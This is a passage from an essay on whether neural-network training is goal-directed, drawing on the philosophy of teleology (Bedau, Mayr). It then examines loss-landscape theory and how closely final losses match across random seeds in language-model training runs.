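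The electromagnet comes from Bedau's reply to another proposal, that the causal link between disturbance and correction must not be simple and direct. His counterexample is a pendulum on a rubber band, hanging from the bob of a second pendulum. A distant waterfall powers the electromagnet, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the temperature of the rubber. The system's causal connections are indirect enough to meet the proposed condition, but it is still just a pendulum.

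Training a large network does have an indirect link. The computer runs the data through the network, measures the error, works backwards through every layer to find the gradient, and only then changes the parameters. On the loss $(\theta-3)^2$, the same rule just moves the parameter a fixed fraction of the way to 3. A large network needs more calculation to find the gradient, but the rule uses the gradient in the same way. If goal-directedness depended on the amount of calculation, adding layers to a network would make its training more goal-directed even if the final loss did not improve.

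### Does a program make the difference?

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr proposed a different test, based on what controls the process. MacNeill (2006), in *Teleological and Teleonomic*, summarises the distinction Mayr drew in a 1974 paper. A teleomatic process reaches its end simply by following natural laws, as when a red-hot iron bar cools or a rock falls. A teleonomic process is directed by a program, as when a fertilised egg develops into an adult or beavers build a dam. Hulswit (1996), in *Teleology*, quotes Mayr's provisional definition of a program as "coded or prearranged information" that controls a process and leads it towards a given end. Lee and McShea note that the ball in the bowl is teleomatic by this test.

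An optimizer, the part of the training software that turns gradients into updates, is literally a program. Mayr did not limit teleonomy to living things, and MacNeill's summary includes man-made machines among the things that behave teleonomically. *Darwin-L Message Log 1:153* (1993), a posting of extracts from Mayr's essays, includes his view that an organism's purposive actions, so far as they depend on its genetic code, are no more and no less purposive than those of a suitably programmed computer. Training therefore seems to be teleonomic.

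A computer can simulate a marble in syrup. The software stores a position, calculates the slope there and moves the position slightly downhill, which is the same arithmetic as gradient descent. Since prearranged information controls the simulation, the simulated marble would be teleonomic, while a glass marble following the same path would be teleomatic. If we instead say that the simulation's program leads to no given end because it is only meant to imitate a marble, then identical code would be teleonomic or not depending on what the programmer wanted from it.

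In *The Idea of Teleology*, Mayr (1992) distinguishes a goal from an endpoint. A rainstorm ends when the rain stops, but stopping is not its goal. Mayr explains that, in Aristotle's usage, a goal is something ordinarily anticipated at the outset, such as the adult that a fertilised egg will become. Training software does not contain a description of the final parameters, but it does contain the loss function, which ranks every possible outcome. It is hard to say whether containing such a ranking amounts to anticipating a goal.

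The way a process stops is also a poor guide to whether it is goal-directed. Mayr says that teleomatic processes stop when they have used up some potential, like iron that has finished cooling, or when they meet an outside obstacle, like a stone that hits the ground. A training run that reaches a valley floor has used up its gradient, which would make it teleomatic, but many runs stop earlier because the program sets a number of steps. Hulswit objects that an athlete who runs a race as fast as possible also uses up a potential, yet clearly has a goal. He also argues that the law of gravity could count as a program if the definition of a program dropped its unclear words about coded information, because the law controls a process and leads it towards an end.

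Nagel objected that a program can control a process that has no goal. He gave the example of the knee-jerk reflex, which he considered program-controlled but not persistent. He also pointed out that people do not normally mention programs when they define goal-directed processes. Suppes agreed in his *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited and Other Essays*, arguing that we attribute goals to behaviour without being able to inspect a program behind it. Training is unusual because we can inspect all of the code. The code contains an instruction to subtract a multiple of the gradient, and the dispute was about whether following that instruction is more than rolling downhill.

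Mayr's distinction does affect the comparison between training and evolution. Like Okasha, he denied that natural selection is goal-directed. His reason was that it rewards past successes and does not plan for the future. This doesn't show that training has no goal, even if training resembles selection in other ways, because what mattered to Mayr was whether a program runs the process, and training is run by one, unlike natural selection.

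### Bedau's answer: value

Bedau concludes that adding variables, forces or causal steps will never solve the equilibrium problem. He thinks the missing element is value, because nothing need benefit when the marble returns to the bottom. He supports this with two cases in which something does benefit. In one, people put a bowl with a marble in it on a surface and watch the marble to find out how stable the surface is. In the other, an imaginary creature has a similar arrangement in its body and keeps its balance when the marble stays at the bottom. In both cases the marble moves as it did before, but it is now part of a goal-directed system.

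Bedau argues that the person and the creature don't have goals merely because they are much more complicated than a marble. An equilibrium system could be part of an elaborate solar system, with moons, rings and comets, and neither would have a goal.

On Bedau's account, something can be good for a thing only if that thing has interests that do not depend on how anyone else values it. Water is good for a plant in this sense. A steady flow of water also keeps a whirlpool going above a bath drain, but it is not good for the whirlpool, which has no interests. Bedau treats value as necessary but not sufficient for goal-directedness. In a note he relaxes this requirement, allowing that it may be enough that an appropriate person believed or intended the system to be of value.

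An advantage of this account is that it allows for malfunction. Suppose a typing error changes a training target from 3 to 30. Runs from every start now end at 30 and return there after a push, so by the criteria of plasticity and persistence, 30 is the goal. Bedau objects that anyone who accepts all equilibrium systems as goal-directed would have to count a defective system as directed at the wrong goal. If value matters, one can say that the run was meant to reach 3 and went wrong.

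On this account, the goal of training lies outside the run. A list of parameters presumably has no interests, so a low loss benefits the people who will use the network. Two runs could have the same code, data and seed on identical machines, with a company using the result of one in a translation service while the other starts by accident on a forgotten server and nobody ever opens the result. The losses can match at every step, but only the company's run clearly belongs to a goal-directed system, unless the intentions of whoever wrote the software also count for the accidental one. If Bedau is right, comparing losses could not establish that training is goal-directed, however many seeds were included.

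Low loss may not be the goal. The company wants good translations of sentences the network has never seen, and low loss on the training data is only a means to that. Researchers who train a network fifty times to measure the spread between seeds can learn as much from a run that ends badly as from one that ends well. Similarly, the marble's resting place is not the goal of the marble instrument, because its user wants a measurement and learns as much from a marble that keeps rolling as from one that stays still.

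### Objections to the value test

Many theorists would reject the idea that a system's goal can depend on who benefits from it. In the tradition that Tugby describes, goal-directedness is a "here-and-now" property of a system's internal organisation, and a system could have it even if it came about by accident. If a scrapyard accident assembled a working heat-seeking missile, the missile would follow aircraft as well as any other, although nobody had designed or wanted it. Bedau's account seems to imply that this missile has no goal. Tugby also warns that explaining a machine's goal by its designer's intentions explains one goal-related notion by another. Bedau's allowance for intended value is open to the same objection.

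A related worry is that the account is circular if we explain what is good for a thing by its natural function, and then explain its function or goal by what is good for it. Bedau replies that other theories of value are available, and that concepts can be informative even when they depend on each other. His account also allows for the view that people project value onto a world that contains none. It ties goals to value without saying what value is, so if value is a projection, goals are too. He does think it much less controversial that water makes a plant healthier than that an act is just. The usefulness of a trained network is less like the health of a plant, because it depends on what the network's users want.

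It is also unclear how value solves the problem when an equilibrium system happens to be useful. A stream that runs downhill and waters a farmer's field reaches low ground by many routes, flows around obstacles and benefits someone, but it has no goal. Bedau can accept this, because he says only that value is necessary and must play an appropriate role. The marble instrument presumably differs from the stream because people set it up for its benefit. Training easily passes that test, but it then resembles the instrument in that people use it for their own goals.

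Finally, value does not explain why the losses match. The company's run and the accidental run have the same final loss, whether or not anyone benefits. Value affects training only through people, who choose the loss function, abandon settings that fail, and restart runs that go wrong. When the loss suddenly shoots up, engineers often go back to an earlier saved copy, reduce the step size and try again. The engineers and the software together can therefore recover from failures that the software alone could not correct, just as a marble that jumps out of its bowl stays out unless someone puts it back.

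## Why do large networks have so many solutions with nearly the same loss?

The loss landscape of a large network can have infinitely many lowest points. Some exist because different parameter settings produce the same function, and others because different functions can fit the training data equally well. The landscape explanation also depends on the claim that almost any downhill path ends at one of these points. Mathematicians have proved versions of all this for certain kinds of network, but the proofs do not extend to language-model pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

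### The smallest case

The small network with the loss $(ab-1)^2$ has redundant parameters but no undecided function. It computes $f(x)=abx$, and its single training example settles what the product must be. Mathematicians often halve the squared error to simplify the derivatives, which makes the loss

$$L=\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$$

This halves the heights and leaves the valleys in place. Every point on the valley floors, where $ab=1$, computes the same function, $f(x)=x$. We can move along a floor by multiplying $a$ by some number and dividing $b$ by the same number. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, call this kind of change a functional symmetry. It preserves the loss for every dataset because it preserves the function.

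With very small steps, gradient descent becomes gradient flow, a smooth path on which

$$\frac{da}{dt}=(1-ab)\,b,\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=(1-ab)\,a$$

Adding these equations shows that $a+b$ changes at the rate $(1-ab)(a+b)$, and subtracting them shows that $a-b$ changes at the rate $-(1-ab)(a-b)$. Whenever the sum grows by a tiny percentage, the difference shrinks by the same percentage, so their product, $a^2-b^2$, stays constant. A successful run ends at the point where $ab=1$, $a^2-b^2$ has its starting value, and $a+b$ has the same sign as at the start.

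| Start | Value of $a^2-b^2$ | End | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.1) | 3.99 | (2.06, 0.49) | 0 |
| (0.1, 2) | −3.99 | (0.49, 2.06) | 0 |
| (1, −0.99) | 0.02 | (1.005, 0.995) | 0 |
| (0.99, −1) | −0.02 | (−0.995, −1.005) | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | (0, 0) | ½ |

The run from (1, −1) fails because its sum is zero, and zero grown by any percentage is still zero. In the two rows above it, a change of 0.01 sends the run into one valley or the other. A matching final loss is therefore typical in this landscape but not guaranteed.

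Real training takes finite steps, each of which multiplies $a^2-b^2$ by $1-\eta^2(1-ab)^2$. With a step size of 0.1, it falls from 3.99 to about 3.95 in the run from (2, 0.1). *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) proves that the corresponding quantities in larger networks are approximately conserved under stochastic gradient descent, with an error that scales as the square of the step size.

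Other update rules lead to other points on the valley floor. Marcotte and colleagues analyse a simplified version of Adam, a popular optimizer, that uses only the sign of each component of the gradient. This version preserves $|a|-|b|$ instead of $a^2-b^2$, so the run from (2, 0.1) ends near (2.33, 0.43), again with zero loss. Weight decay, another common addition, reduces the size of every parameter slightly at each step. This makes $a^2-b^2$ shrink exponentially towards zero, so the starting point matters less and less. With a decay rate of 0.01, every run that doesn't start on the line $a=-b$ ends at (0.995, 0.995) or (−0.995, −0.995), with a loss of 0.00005. So a setting that barely affects the final loss can affect whether training is equifinal in the parameters.

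### Counting equations

Most datasets can be fit by more than one function. Cooper (2018), in *The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, worked out the dimension of the set of parameters with zero loss. Each training example adds an equation requiring the network's output to equal the target. In three-dimensional space, one equation usually leaves a surface and two usually leave a curve. By the same reasoning, a network with $n$ parameters and $d$ examples should have zero loss on a set of $n-d$ dimensions.

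Cooper proved this under the following assumptions.

- There are more parameters than examples.
- The network's outputs vary smoothly with its parameters.
- The inputs all differ, and each target is a single number.
- The loss is a sum of squared errors, or of errors raised to some other power of at least one.
- The data are "generic", which means that one may first have to alter the targets by an arbitrarily small amount.

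The set of zero-loss solutions is then either empty or a smooth surface of $n-d$ dimensions. If the loss uses squared errors and the examples' equations are independent at a solution, the loss curves upward in $d$ directions there and is flat to second order in the other $n-d$. The small network has two parameters and one example, so its solutions form curves. At each solution, the loss rises across the curve and is flat along it.

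The word "generic" is needed because there are exceptions. If the target were 0 instead of 1, the solutions would be the two lines $a=0$ and $b=0$, which cross at the origin, so they would not form a smooth curve there. With a target of 0.001, the solutions form two separate smooth curves.

More importantly, having more parameters than examples doesn't guarantee that any setting of the parameters fits them all. For example, the model $f(x)=abcx$ has three parameters. If it is trained on two examples, an input of 1 with a target of 1 and an input of 2 with a target of 2, every setting with $abc=1$ fits both. But if the second target were 2.1, no setting would fit both.

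Cooper therefore supplied a construction for feedforward networks, in which signals pass through the layers in one direction. The activation function, which each hidden unit applies to its total input, must be smooth, zero for negative inputs and rising for positive ones. For a network with one hidden layer and as many hidden units as examples, the construction orders the inputs along a direction in which they all have different positions. It gives each unit a threshold just below one of the inputs, so that the first input activates one unit, the next activates two, and so on. It then sets the outgoing weights one at a time, each correcting the output for one more example without disturbing those already fitted. The construction also works for deeper networks if the last hidden layer is wide enough.

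When each target consists of several numbers, each number counts as a constraint. For example, a network with a million parameters that trains on 50,000 images, with ten outputs for each, has 500,000 constraints. Its solutions, if there are any, should therefore form a set of 500,000 dimensions.

Many of these solutions are different functions, unlike those of the small network. *Don't Stop Me Yet* (Jacobsen, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2026) fitted a network to seven points and then sampled its zero-loss parameter settings. The resulting curves all passed through the seven points but varied elsewhere. The review *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (E, Ma and colleagues, 2020) notes that some settings with no training error do very badly on new data. A large set of zero-loss solutions can therefore explain why runs match on their training data, but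 not why they would match on held-out text, which is one of the things van der Wal and colleagues compared.

### When descent reaches a solution

Cooper's result is about where the solutions are, but gradient descent might still fail to find them. The traditional proofs that it succeeds assume a convex landscape, one in which the loss halfway between two points is never higher than the average of their losses. The small network's landscape is not convex, because the points (2.06, 0.49) and (0.49, 2.06) both have zero loss, but the loss halfway between them, at about (1.27, 1.27), is 0.19. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2021), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, show that a curved set of solutions generally rules out convexity even very close to a solution.

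They use a different condition, which they call PL* after the mathematicians Polyak and Łojasiewicz. Some positive number $\mu$ must satisfy

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla L\|^2\ \ge\ \mu L$$

throughout a region. In words, the slope must be steep wherever the loss is high, which leaves no raised flat place for a run to stop. For the small network, the left side equals $(a^2+b^2)L$, so the condition holds in any region that keeps some distance from the origin.

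Under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the square of the slope. If PL* holds along the path, the loss therefore shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-2\mu t}$, and the path is at most $\sqrt{2L_0/\mu}$ long, where $L_0$ is the starting loss. The run can't move farther than this from its starting point, so PL* only needs to hold within that distance.

The start at (2, 0.1) has a loss of 0.32. Within a distance of 0.6 from it, $a^2+b^2$ never drops below about 1.97, so the path can be at most 0.57 long. The run must therefore reach zero loss inside that disc, and it does so about 0.39 from its start. For the start at (1, −1), any disc big enough to contain the longest possible path would also contain the origin, where $a^2+b^2$ is zero, so the argument doesn't guarantee that the run reaches zero loss. Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary gradient descent with a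 small enough step size. For stochastic gradient descent, the guarantee holds with high probability.

In larger networks, $\mu$ depends on whether training can correct the errors on all the examples independently. Liu and colleagues measure this with the tangent kernel, a table with a row and a column for every training example. Each entry shows how much a small parameter change that raises the output on one example also raises it on another. When the loss is half the sum of squared errors, $\mu$ can be the smallest eigenvalue of this table. If that eigenvalue is zero, there is some combination of errors that no small parameter change would reduce.

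With fewer parameters than examples, the smallest eigenvalue is always zero. With more, it should be zero only on a set with $m-n+1$ fewer dimensions than the parameter space, where $m$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of examples. (These letters follow Liu and colleagues and differ from Cooper's.) For the small network, the set has two fewer dimensions than the parameter space, so it is a single point, the origin. Extra parameters make the bad settings rarer still. However, runs from a larger set of starts can end at a rare bad setting, as every run that begins on the line $a=-b$ ends at the origin.

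Going from "most settings" to "almost any start" requires a very wide network. Liu and colleagues prove that if the layers are wide enough, PL* holds with high probability in a large enough ball around a random start. Each of the many parameters then needs to move only slightly to fit the data, so the tangent kernel hardly changes during training. The theorem assumes squared error, smooth activation functions and standard random initialization. Within those limits, it is the closest available result to a proof of the reply's claim that almost any downhill path ends at a solution.

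### Spare units and joined valleys

Extra width also helps the small network. With several hidden units, it computes $f(x)=(a_1b_1+a_2b_2+\dots)x$, and gradient flow gets stuck only if $a_i=-b_i$ in every unit. With two units, two exact equalities must hold instead of one.

A second unit also connects the two valleys. With one unit, every path between them passes through a point where $ab=0$ and the loss is ½. With two units, the first can shrink from (1, 1) to (0, 0) while the second grows from (0, 0) to (1, 1), keeping the sum of the products at 1 and the loss at zero. The first can then grow to (−1, −1) while the second shrinks back to (0, 0), again keeping the loss at zero.

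*Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) proves something similar for nonlinear networks. The proof starts with a network just big enough to reach zero loss and assumes that it has only one solution, apart from reorderings of its hidden units. If that network has three hidden units, they can be ordered in six ways, so it has six isolated solutions. With a fourth unit, the solution set consists of 60 flat pieces, all connected to one another.

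The connection works because a spare unit with an outgoing weight of zero has no effect on the output, whatever its incoming weights are.

1. Change the spare unit's incoming weights until they match those of a working unit.
2. Transfer the working unit's outgoing weight to the spare unit gradually, keeping the total constant.
3. The original unit now has an outgoing weight of zero and is itself spare.

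Repeating these moves can put the units in any order without ever changing the function the network computes. In a deeper network, one extra unit in each hidden layer is enough.

Splitting units in this way also multiplies saddle points. Any stationary point of a smaller network, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not, turns into whole families of stationary points in a larger one. These families far outnumber the pieces of the solution set when there are few spare units, but are far outnumbered by them when there are many. For example, if 30 units are just enough and the network has 300, the number of saddle families from splitting is at most about 0.00004 times the number of solution pieces, as long as the smaller networks do not have too many distinct stationary points of their own. This ratio compares the number of pieces, not their sizes, and both kinds of piece are tiny compared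 with the whole parameter space.

The experiments of Şimşek and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. They trained networks of different widths to imitate a fixed network with four hidden units, using 50 random starts for each width. Networks with five units reached zero loss from only some of the starts, whereas networks with 45 units did so consistently. The five-unit networks had enough parameters for a perfect fit, but their final losses still differed. Evidently, the existence of solutions is not enough to make final losses match, and the match appears when networks have many more units than a perfect fit requires.

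Low-loss valleys also seem to connect the solutions that networks of practical size reach in separate training runs. *The Critical Locus of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Cooper, 2020) describes experiments in which several groups trained a network twice and could often construct a path between the two different solutions along which the loss rose very little. Draxler, Garipov and their colleagues published the best-known examples in 2018. Later proofs show that such paths exist for networks in which removing half of the units barely raises the loss.

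These low-loss paths are evidence against the idea that solutions sit in separate pits that happen to be equally deep. But experimenters find the paths by searching between two solutions they already have. Gradient descent would not travel along a level path, because it would have no slope to follow. Low loss along the whole path also doesn't mean that the network computes the same function at every point.

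### Where the proofs run out

The convergence theorems require extremely wide networks. In the theorem of Liu and colleagues, the required width is proportional to the number of examples and inversely proportional to $\mu^{6L+2}$, among other factors, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers. With ten hidden layers, the exponent is 62. E and colleagues report a theorem for a single hidden layer whose width must grow at least as the square of the number of examples. For 50,000 examples, that is 2.5 billion units, before several other factors. They call the outcome disappointing because a network this wide does no better on new data than one whose first layer stays at its random starting values.

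Cooper compares three degrees of overparameterization. In the realistic one, the number of parameters is only modestly larger than the number of examples, and each layer's width is around the square root of the number of examples, or about 1,000 for a million examples. The second requires a width greater than the number of examples, so over a million. In the most extreme, the width grows as a higher power of the number of examples. The proofs that descent succeeds are strongest in this last case, but nobody uses networks that wide.

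Several groups have proved that deep nonlinear networks have bad local minima, low points that are not the lowest, under assumptions mild enough to include some real networks. E and colleagues cite evidence that small networks trained to imitate another network have such minima for nearly all targets, and that descent often ends in them. Larger networks appear to avoid them. The review lists two open questions: whether large networks have bad minima, and how wide a region of starting points would lead to them.

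Some saddle points may also be hard to leave. In the small network, the surface curves downward from the origin along $a=b$, and descent has been proven to escape saddles of this kind efficiently. For $f(x)=abcx$, every second derivative at the origin is zero, so there is no direction of downward curvature. Starting with every parameter at 0.01, gradient flow takes about 5 units of time to bring both parameters of the small network to 0.9, but about 100 to bring all three parameters of $f(x)=abcx$ to the same value.

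Cooper found that networks with at least four layers of weights contain whole surfaces of stationary points with no downward curvature, at least when the activation function is smooth and passes through zero. No existing theorem guaranteed that descent would avoid getting stuck there, but Cooper does not show that this causes failures in practice.

### Does any of this cover language-model pretraining?

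Pythia-410M, the largest model in the PolyPythias runs, was trained on about 300 billion tokens (words and word fragments), or roughly 730 per parameter. If each token supplies at least one equation, Cooper's formula gives a negative number of dimensions, and the theorem's first assumption fails.

The model also finishes well above zero loss, so it has not reached the kind of solution the theorem describes, and the counting argument, as stated, does not apply to it. Text contains contradictory constraints because the same few words often have different continuations. Even with perfectly predictable text, the standard loss would only approach zero as the parameter values grew without limit.

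The PL* condition also fails when there are far more examples than parameters, because the tangent kernel then always has an eigenvalue of zero. Liu and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and proposed a weaker condition, which requires a steep slope only while the loss is above some threshold. Descent then gets below the threshold regardless of what the landscape looks like further down. If the threshold were just above the lowest loss the model can reach, all runs would end between the two, with nearly the same loss.

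This would be a good explanation if someone could show that the condition holds. Liu and colleagues assume it for systems of this kind but do not prove it. They also had in mind models with roughly as many constraints as parameters, whereas the ratio here is 730 to one.

Contradictory data do not remove every flat direction, however. Give the small network two examples, both with an input of 1, and targets of 0 and 2. The average loss is

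$$\tfrac12(ab-1)^2+\tfrac12$$

No values of $a$ and $b$ fit both examples, so Cooper's zero-loss set is empty. The lowest loss is now ½, but every point on the curves $ab=1$ still attains it, and a thousand more contradictory examples with the same input would only move those curves. Redundant parameters produce flat directions no matter how much data there is.

Recent theory has extended this part of the explanation to transformers, the networks used for language models. A transformer's attention layers compute how much each token draws on the others by multiplying two matrices together. As with $a$ and $b$, both matrices can change while their product stays the same. If the layer compares vectors with 64 components, a plain attention unit has a 4,096-dimensional family of such changes. Marcotte and colleagues worked out every quantity that gradient flow conserves in a single attention layer,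 and Nguyen and Montúfar did the same for layers with several attention units in parallel. Their results hold for any dataset, so they apply even though tokens outnumber parameters.

Nguyen and Montúfar also show that symmetries and conserved quantities do not correspond one to one. When $a$ and $b$ are replaced by two-by-two matrices, there are four independent symmetries but only three independent conserved quantities. Marcotte and colleagues tested attention layers numerically with the simplified Adam rule and found no conserved quantities, except when every matrix was a single number. The flat directions remain under any optimizer because they depend on the function, not on the path training took.

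Symmetries explain why one solution has so many copies with exactly the same loss, but not why two independent runs should arrive at copies of the same solution, or at different solutions with the same loss. The theory of 2025 and 2026 adds little on this question. Jacobsen and colleagues still derive the flat directions from the network having more parameters than training examples.

Runs can also reach the same final loss without there being many solutions. The loss $(\theta-3)^2+1$, which comes from one parameter and two examples, has a single minimum, and every run with a suitable step size ends there with a loss of 1. E and colleagues point out that the loss function largely determines the solution when there are more data than parameters, but that the choice of solution depends on details of the training algorithm when there are more parameters than data. Language models could resemble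 the one-parameter case if all runs approached the same lower limit on the loss. However, their loss landscapes are not simple bowls, and isolated minima can have different losses.

An older line of theory suggests another explanation, based on where training starts. E and colleagues describe it for networks with one hidden layer whose output is an average over the units. In a very wide network of this kind, the loss depends on how the units' weights are distributed, not on which unit has which weights, and gradient descent acts on that distribution. Different seeds draw their starting weights from the same distribution, so in these terms they start in nearly the same place.

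A wide version of the small network has 10,000 hidden units and outputs the average of the products $a_ib_i$, with each weight initially drawn from a standard normal distribution. At the start, this average is within about 0.01 of zero for most seeds. Under gradient flow, the loss curve depends only on the initial averages of $(a_i+b_i)^2$ and $(a_i-b_i)^2$, which are both close to 2 for every seed. Runs from different seeds therefore have nearly the same loss throughout training. This is also true with contradictory data, although the loss then cannot fall below ½.

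This explanation hasn't been proven for Pythia, which has many layers and a much more complicated structure, but its testable consequences differ from those of the counting argument. If similar starting distributions produce the match, the losses should agree throughout training, and quadrupling the width should roughly halve the spread between seeds. If the match comes only from an abundance of zero-loss solutions, there is no reason to expect the losses to agree until they are close to zero, and Pythia-410M's loss never gets that low.

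## How closely do final losses match across seeds, and when do they not?

Final loss is the simplest candidate for the end state that all runs share. It tends to vary across seeds only in the second or third decimal place, but whether that counts as close depends on what we compare it with. Some runs end with a loss much further from the rest, and others match the rest in loss but lack an ability that the rest have.

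### Measured spreads

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained language models with 300 million parameters on the same 200 million tokens of web text 16 times over. They changed the starting parameters, the order of the data, or both, and trained five models in each case. They measured every model's loss on the same held-out text.

| What differed between the five runs | Standard deviation of the final loss |
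|---|---|
| Starting parameters and data order | 0.0082 |
| Starting parameters only | 0.0076 |
| Data order only | 0.0072 |

If the two sources of randomness contributed independently, changing both should have given a spread of about 0.0105, the square root of the sum of their squared individual spreads. The measured spread is lower, and changing either source alone produces most of it. Kim and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier findings that a little instability is enough to cause most of the variation in final loss.

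Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If final losses follow a bell curve, a measured value of 0.0082 is compatible with a true value between about 0.005 and 0.024, so the order of the three rows may be due to chance. Still, final losses varied about as much across runs that began from identical parameters as across runs that began from different ones. The final loss therefore seems to depend little on the starting parameters, as equifinality in the loss requires.

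An older study of machine translation found smaller spreads. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues (2021) trained English-to-German models of eight sizes with four seeds each. The standard deviation across seeds, averaged over the sizes, was 0.0025 for the training loss and between 0.0021 and 0.0057 for the loss on ten test sets. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Kim and colleagues, because the task was different and Ghorbani and colleagues used the median over the last 50,000 steps as each run's final test loss, which smooths out fluctuations within a run. Their models also differed in depth but not width, so the results don't test the prediction that quadrupling a network's width should halve the spread.

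### Close compared with what?

Suppose a language model's loss starts at 10.8 and ends at 3.0, with a spread of 0.008 in final loss across seeds. Assume for this example that no model could get below 1.7 on this text. We can express the spread in several ways.

| Yardstick | Size | Spread as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| The fall from the starting loss | 7.8 | 0.1% |
| The final loss itself | 3.0 | 0.3% |
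| The excess over the floor | 1.3 | 0.6% |

Final losses look most alike when measured against the fall from the starting loss, because much of that fall is easy to achieve. Van der Wal and colleagues cite earlier work showing that language models rely at first on how common each token is, and only later on context. A run that stopped at 3.5 instead of 3.0 would not be considered a match for the others, since its excess would be 38% larger, but it would still have achieved 94% of the fall.

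The excess is a better yardstick because it leaves out the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove. Since the floor is usually unknown, researchers estimate it by training models of several sizes and extending the trend. For their 200 million tokens, Kim and colleagues fitted the formula

$$\hat L(N) = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. For a model with 300 million parameters, the first term is about 0.17, so the spread of 0.0082 is about 5% of the excess. By this measure the real runs agree much less closely than those in the invented example, even though the spread is almost the same.

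The limit of 3.43 applies only to training a single, ever larger model. Kim and colleagues estimate that averaging the outputs of more and more 300-million-parameter models would bring the loss down to 3.27. If 3.27 is the floor, the spread is about 2.5% of the loss above it. The true floor could be lower still, so any such percentage may change if better methods revise the estimate.

We can also measure the gap by how much extra computing it would take to close. According to the formula, lowering the loss by 0.0082 would take about 5% more parameters, and therefore about 5% more computing if the number of passes through the data stayed the same. An engineer would probably call that a small difference. But closing a gap takes more computing when the loss is falling slowly. In the invented example, closing a gap of 0.008 takes about 6% more computing if the excess shrinks in proportion to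 $C^{-0.1}$, where $C$ is the amount of computing, and about 13% more if it shrinks in proportion to $C^{-0.05}$.

These measures show only how close the runs are to one another, so none of them provides the chance baseline needed to argue from matching losses. Untrained models also agree closely, at a loss of around 10.8, so agreement at 3.0 is more impressive only because 3.0 is so far below 10.8.

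### Runs that go wrong

Two of the fifty PolyPythias runs clearly failed. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the final accuracy of the ten seeds at each model size on four sets of test questions, and counted a run as an outlier if its accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean for its size. The only outliers were seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model, Pythia-410M. They were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss during training.

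This method can find rare failures but may miss common ones, because the failed runs increase the standard deviation. If three of ten seeds did equally badly and the other seven equally well, each of the three would be only about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, so none would count as an outlier.

The two outlier runs differed from the others long before their accuracy fell. Van der Wal and colleagues used statistics of each saved checkpoint's parameters, such as their overall size, to fit a statistical model that sorted the checkpoints into five states. The other runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers entered the third state too early, never made the usual move to the fourth, and fell back to earlier states. These differences were of little use as a warning, however, because predicting the final accuracy reliably required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps.

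Small networks can also fail by getting stuck at a higher loss. Haga (2024), in *Machine learning analysis of dimensional reduction conjecture for nonequilibrium Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless transition*, trained small convolutional networks to tell apart the outputs of two physics simulations. With larger inputs, some runs ended with a higher loss and poor accuracy even where the two simulations were easy to distinguish. Haga attributes this to local minima. The network did not lack parameters, since at the largest input size it had more than 100,000 weights and only 8,000 training examples. But each run made only 30 passes through the data, which may be too few to distinguish a local minimum from a long plateau.

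### Same loss, missing ability

A run can also have an ordinary loss and still fail a specific task. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the PolyPythias models could continue a sequence of digits that had started to repeat. All ten seeds could at 160 million and 410 million parameters, but at smaller sizes some seeds never learned to. So the two outliers with loss spikes passed this test, while some smaller models failed it even though van der Wal and colleagues had not flagged them.

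Such failures barely change the average loss because few tokens depend on any one ability. Suppose one token in a thousand requires the model to continue a repeated sequence, and a model that can't do this has an extra loss of 3 on each of those tokens. Its average loss rises by only 0.003, well within the spread that Kim and colleagues measured between ordinary runs.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied this kind of variation with far more seeds. They used hundreds of seeds to train small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes the runs formed two groups, one that could usually do the longer sums and one that usually could not. Single-layer models never learned the longer sums, although they were perfectly accurate at the lengths they had trained on.

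The same thing happened with a larger model. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters, and replaced the weights in its last attention layer and output layer with random values. They then trained it further on mixtures of news and multiple-choice questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When questions made up 5% of the data, most runs scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, the runs split into two groups, one still near zero and the other at or above 25%, the score for guessing. Above 20%, all 80 seeds scored about as well as guessing or better.

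To check whether the split came from marking answers as simply right or wrong, Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answers, which can improve gradually. They still found two groups. However, this was the loss on the test of the ability, and the average loss over ordinary text could still form a single narrow group.

### What failures do to each side's case

The argument from matching losses can hold even if a few runs fail, since goal-directed systems sometimes miss their goals, but researchers have to count those failures. If they discard the failed runs and report the spread of the rest, the agreement is partly a result of that selection. Small experiments can also miss failures by chance. If one run in 25 fails, as in PolyPythias, a set of five runs has an 82% chance of containing no failures. Even if one in five fails, as at its largest model size, the chance is still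 33%.

A loss spike is also an unplanned test of persistence, since a run that brings its loss back down has compensated for a disturbance. The two outliers are at best weak evidence of such compensation, because their final accuracy was well below that of the other runs of their size.

The landscape explanation is also compatible with some failed runs, because it requires only that *almost* any downhill path end at a low loss. Loss spikes are a separate problem for it. A run whose loss jumps is not following a downhill path, so a landscape full of good solutions can't guarantee that the run will end well. The outcome also depends on the step size and the noise in the gradient, which are part of the update rule.

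If larger networks have more ways to reach a solution, they should fail less often. The repetition test fits this pattern, but the two spikes do not, since both occurred at the largest size. If two failures fell at random among fifty runs, the chance that both would be at that size is about 4%. This hints at a trend, but two runs are too few to establish one.

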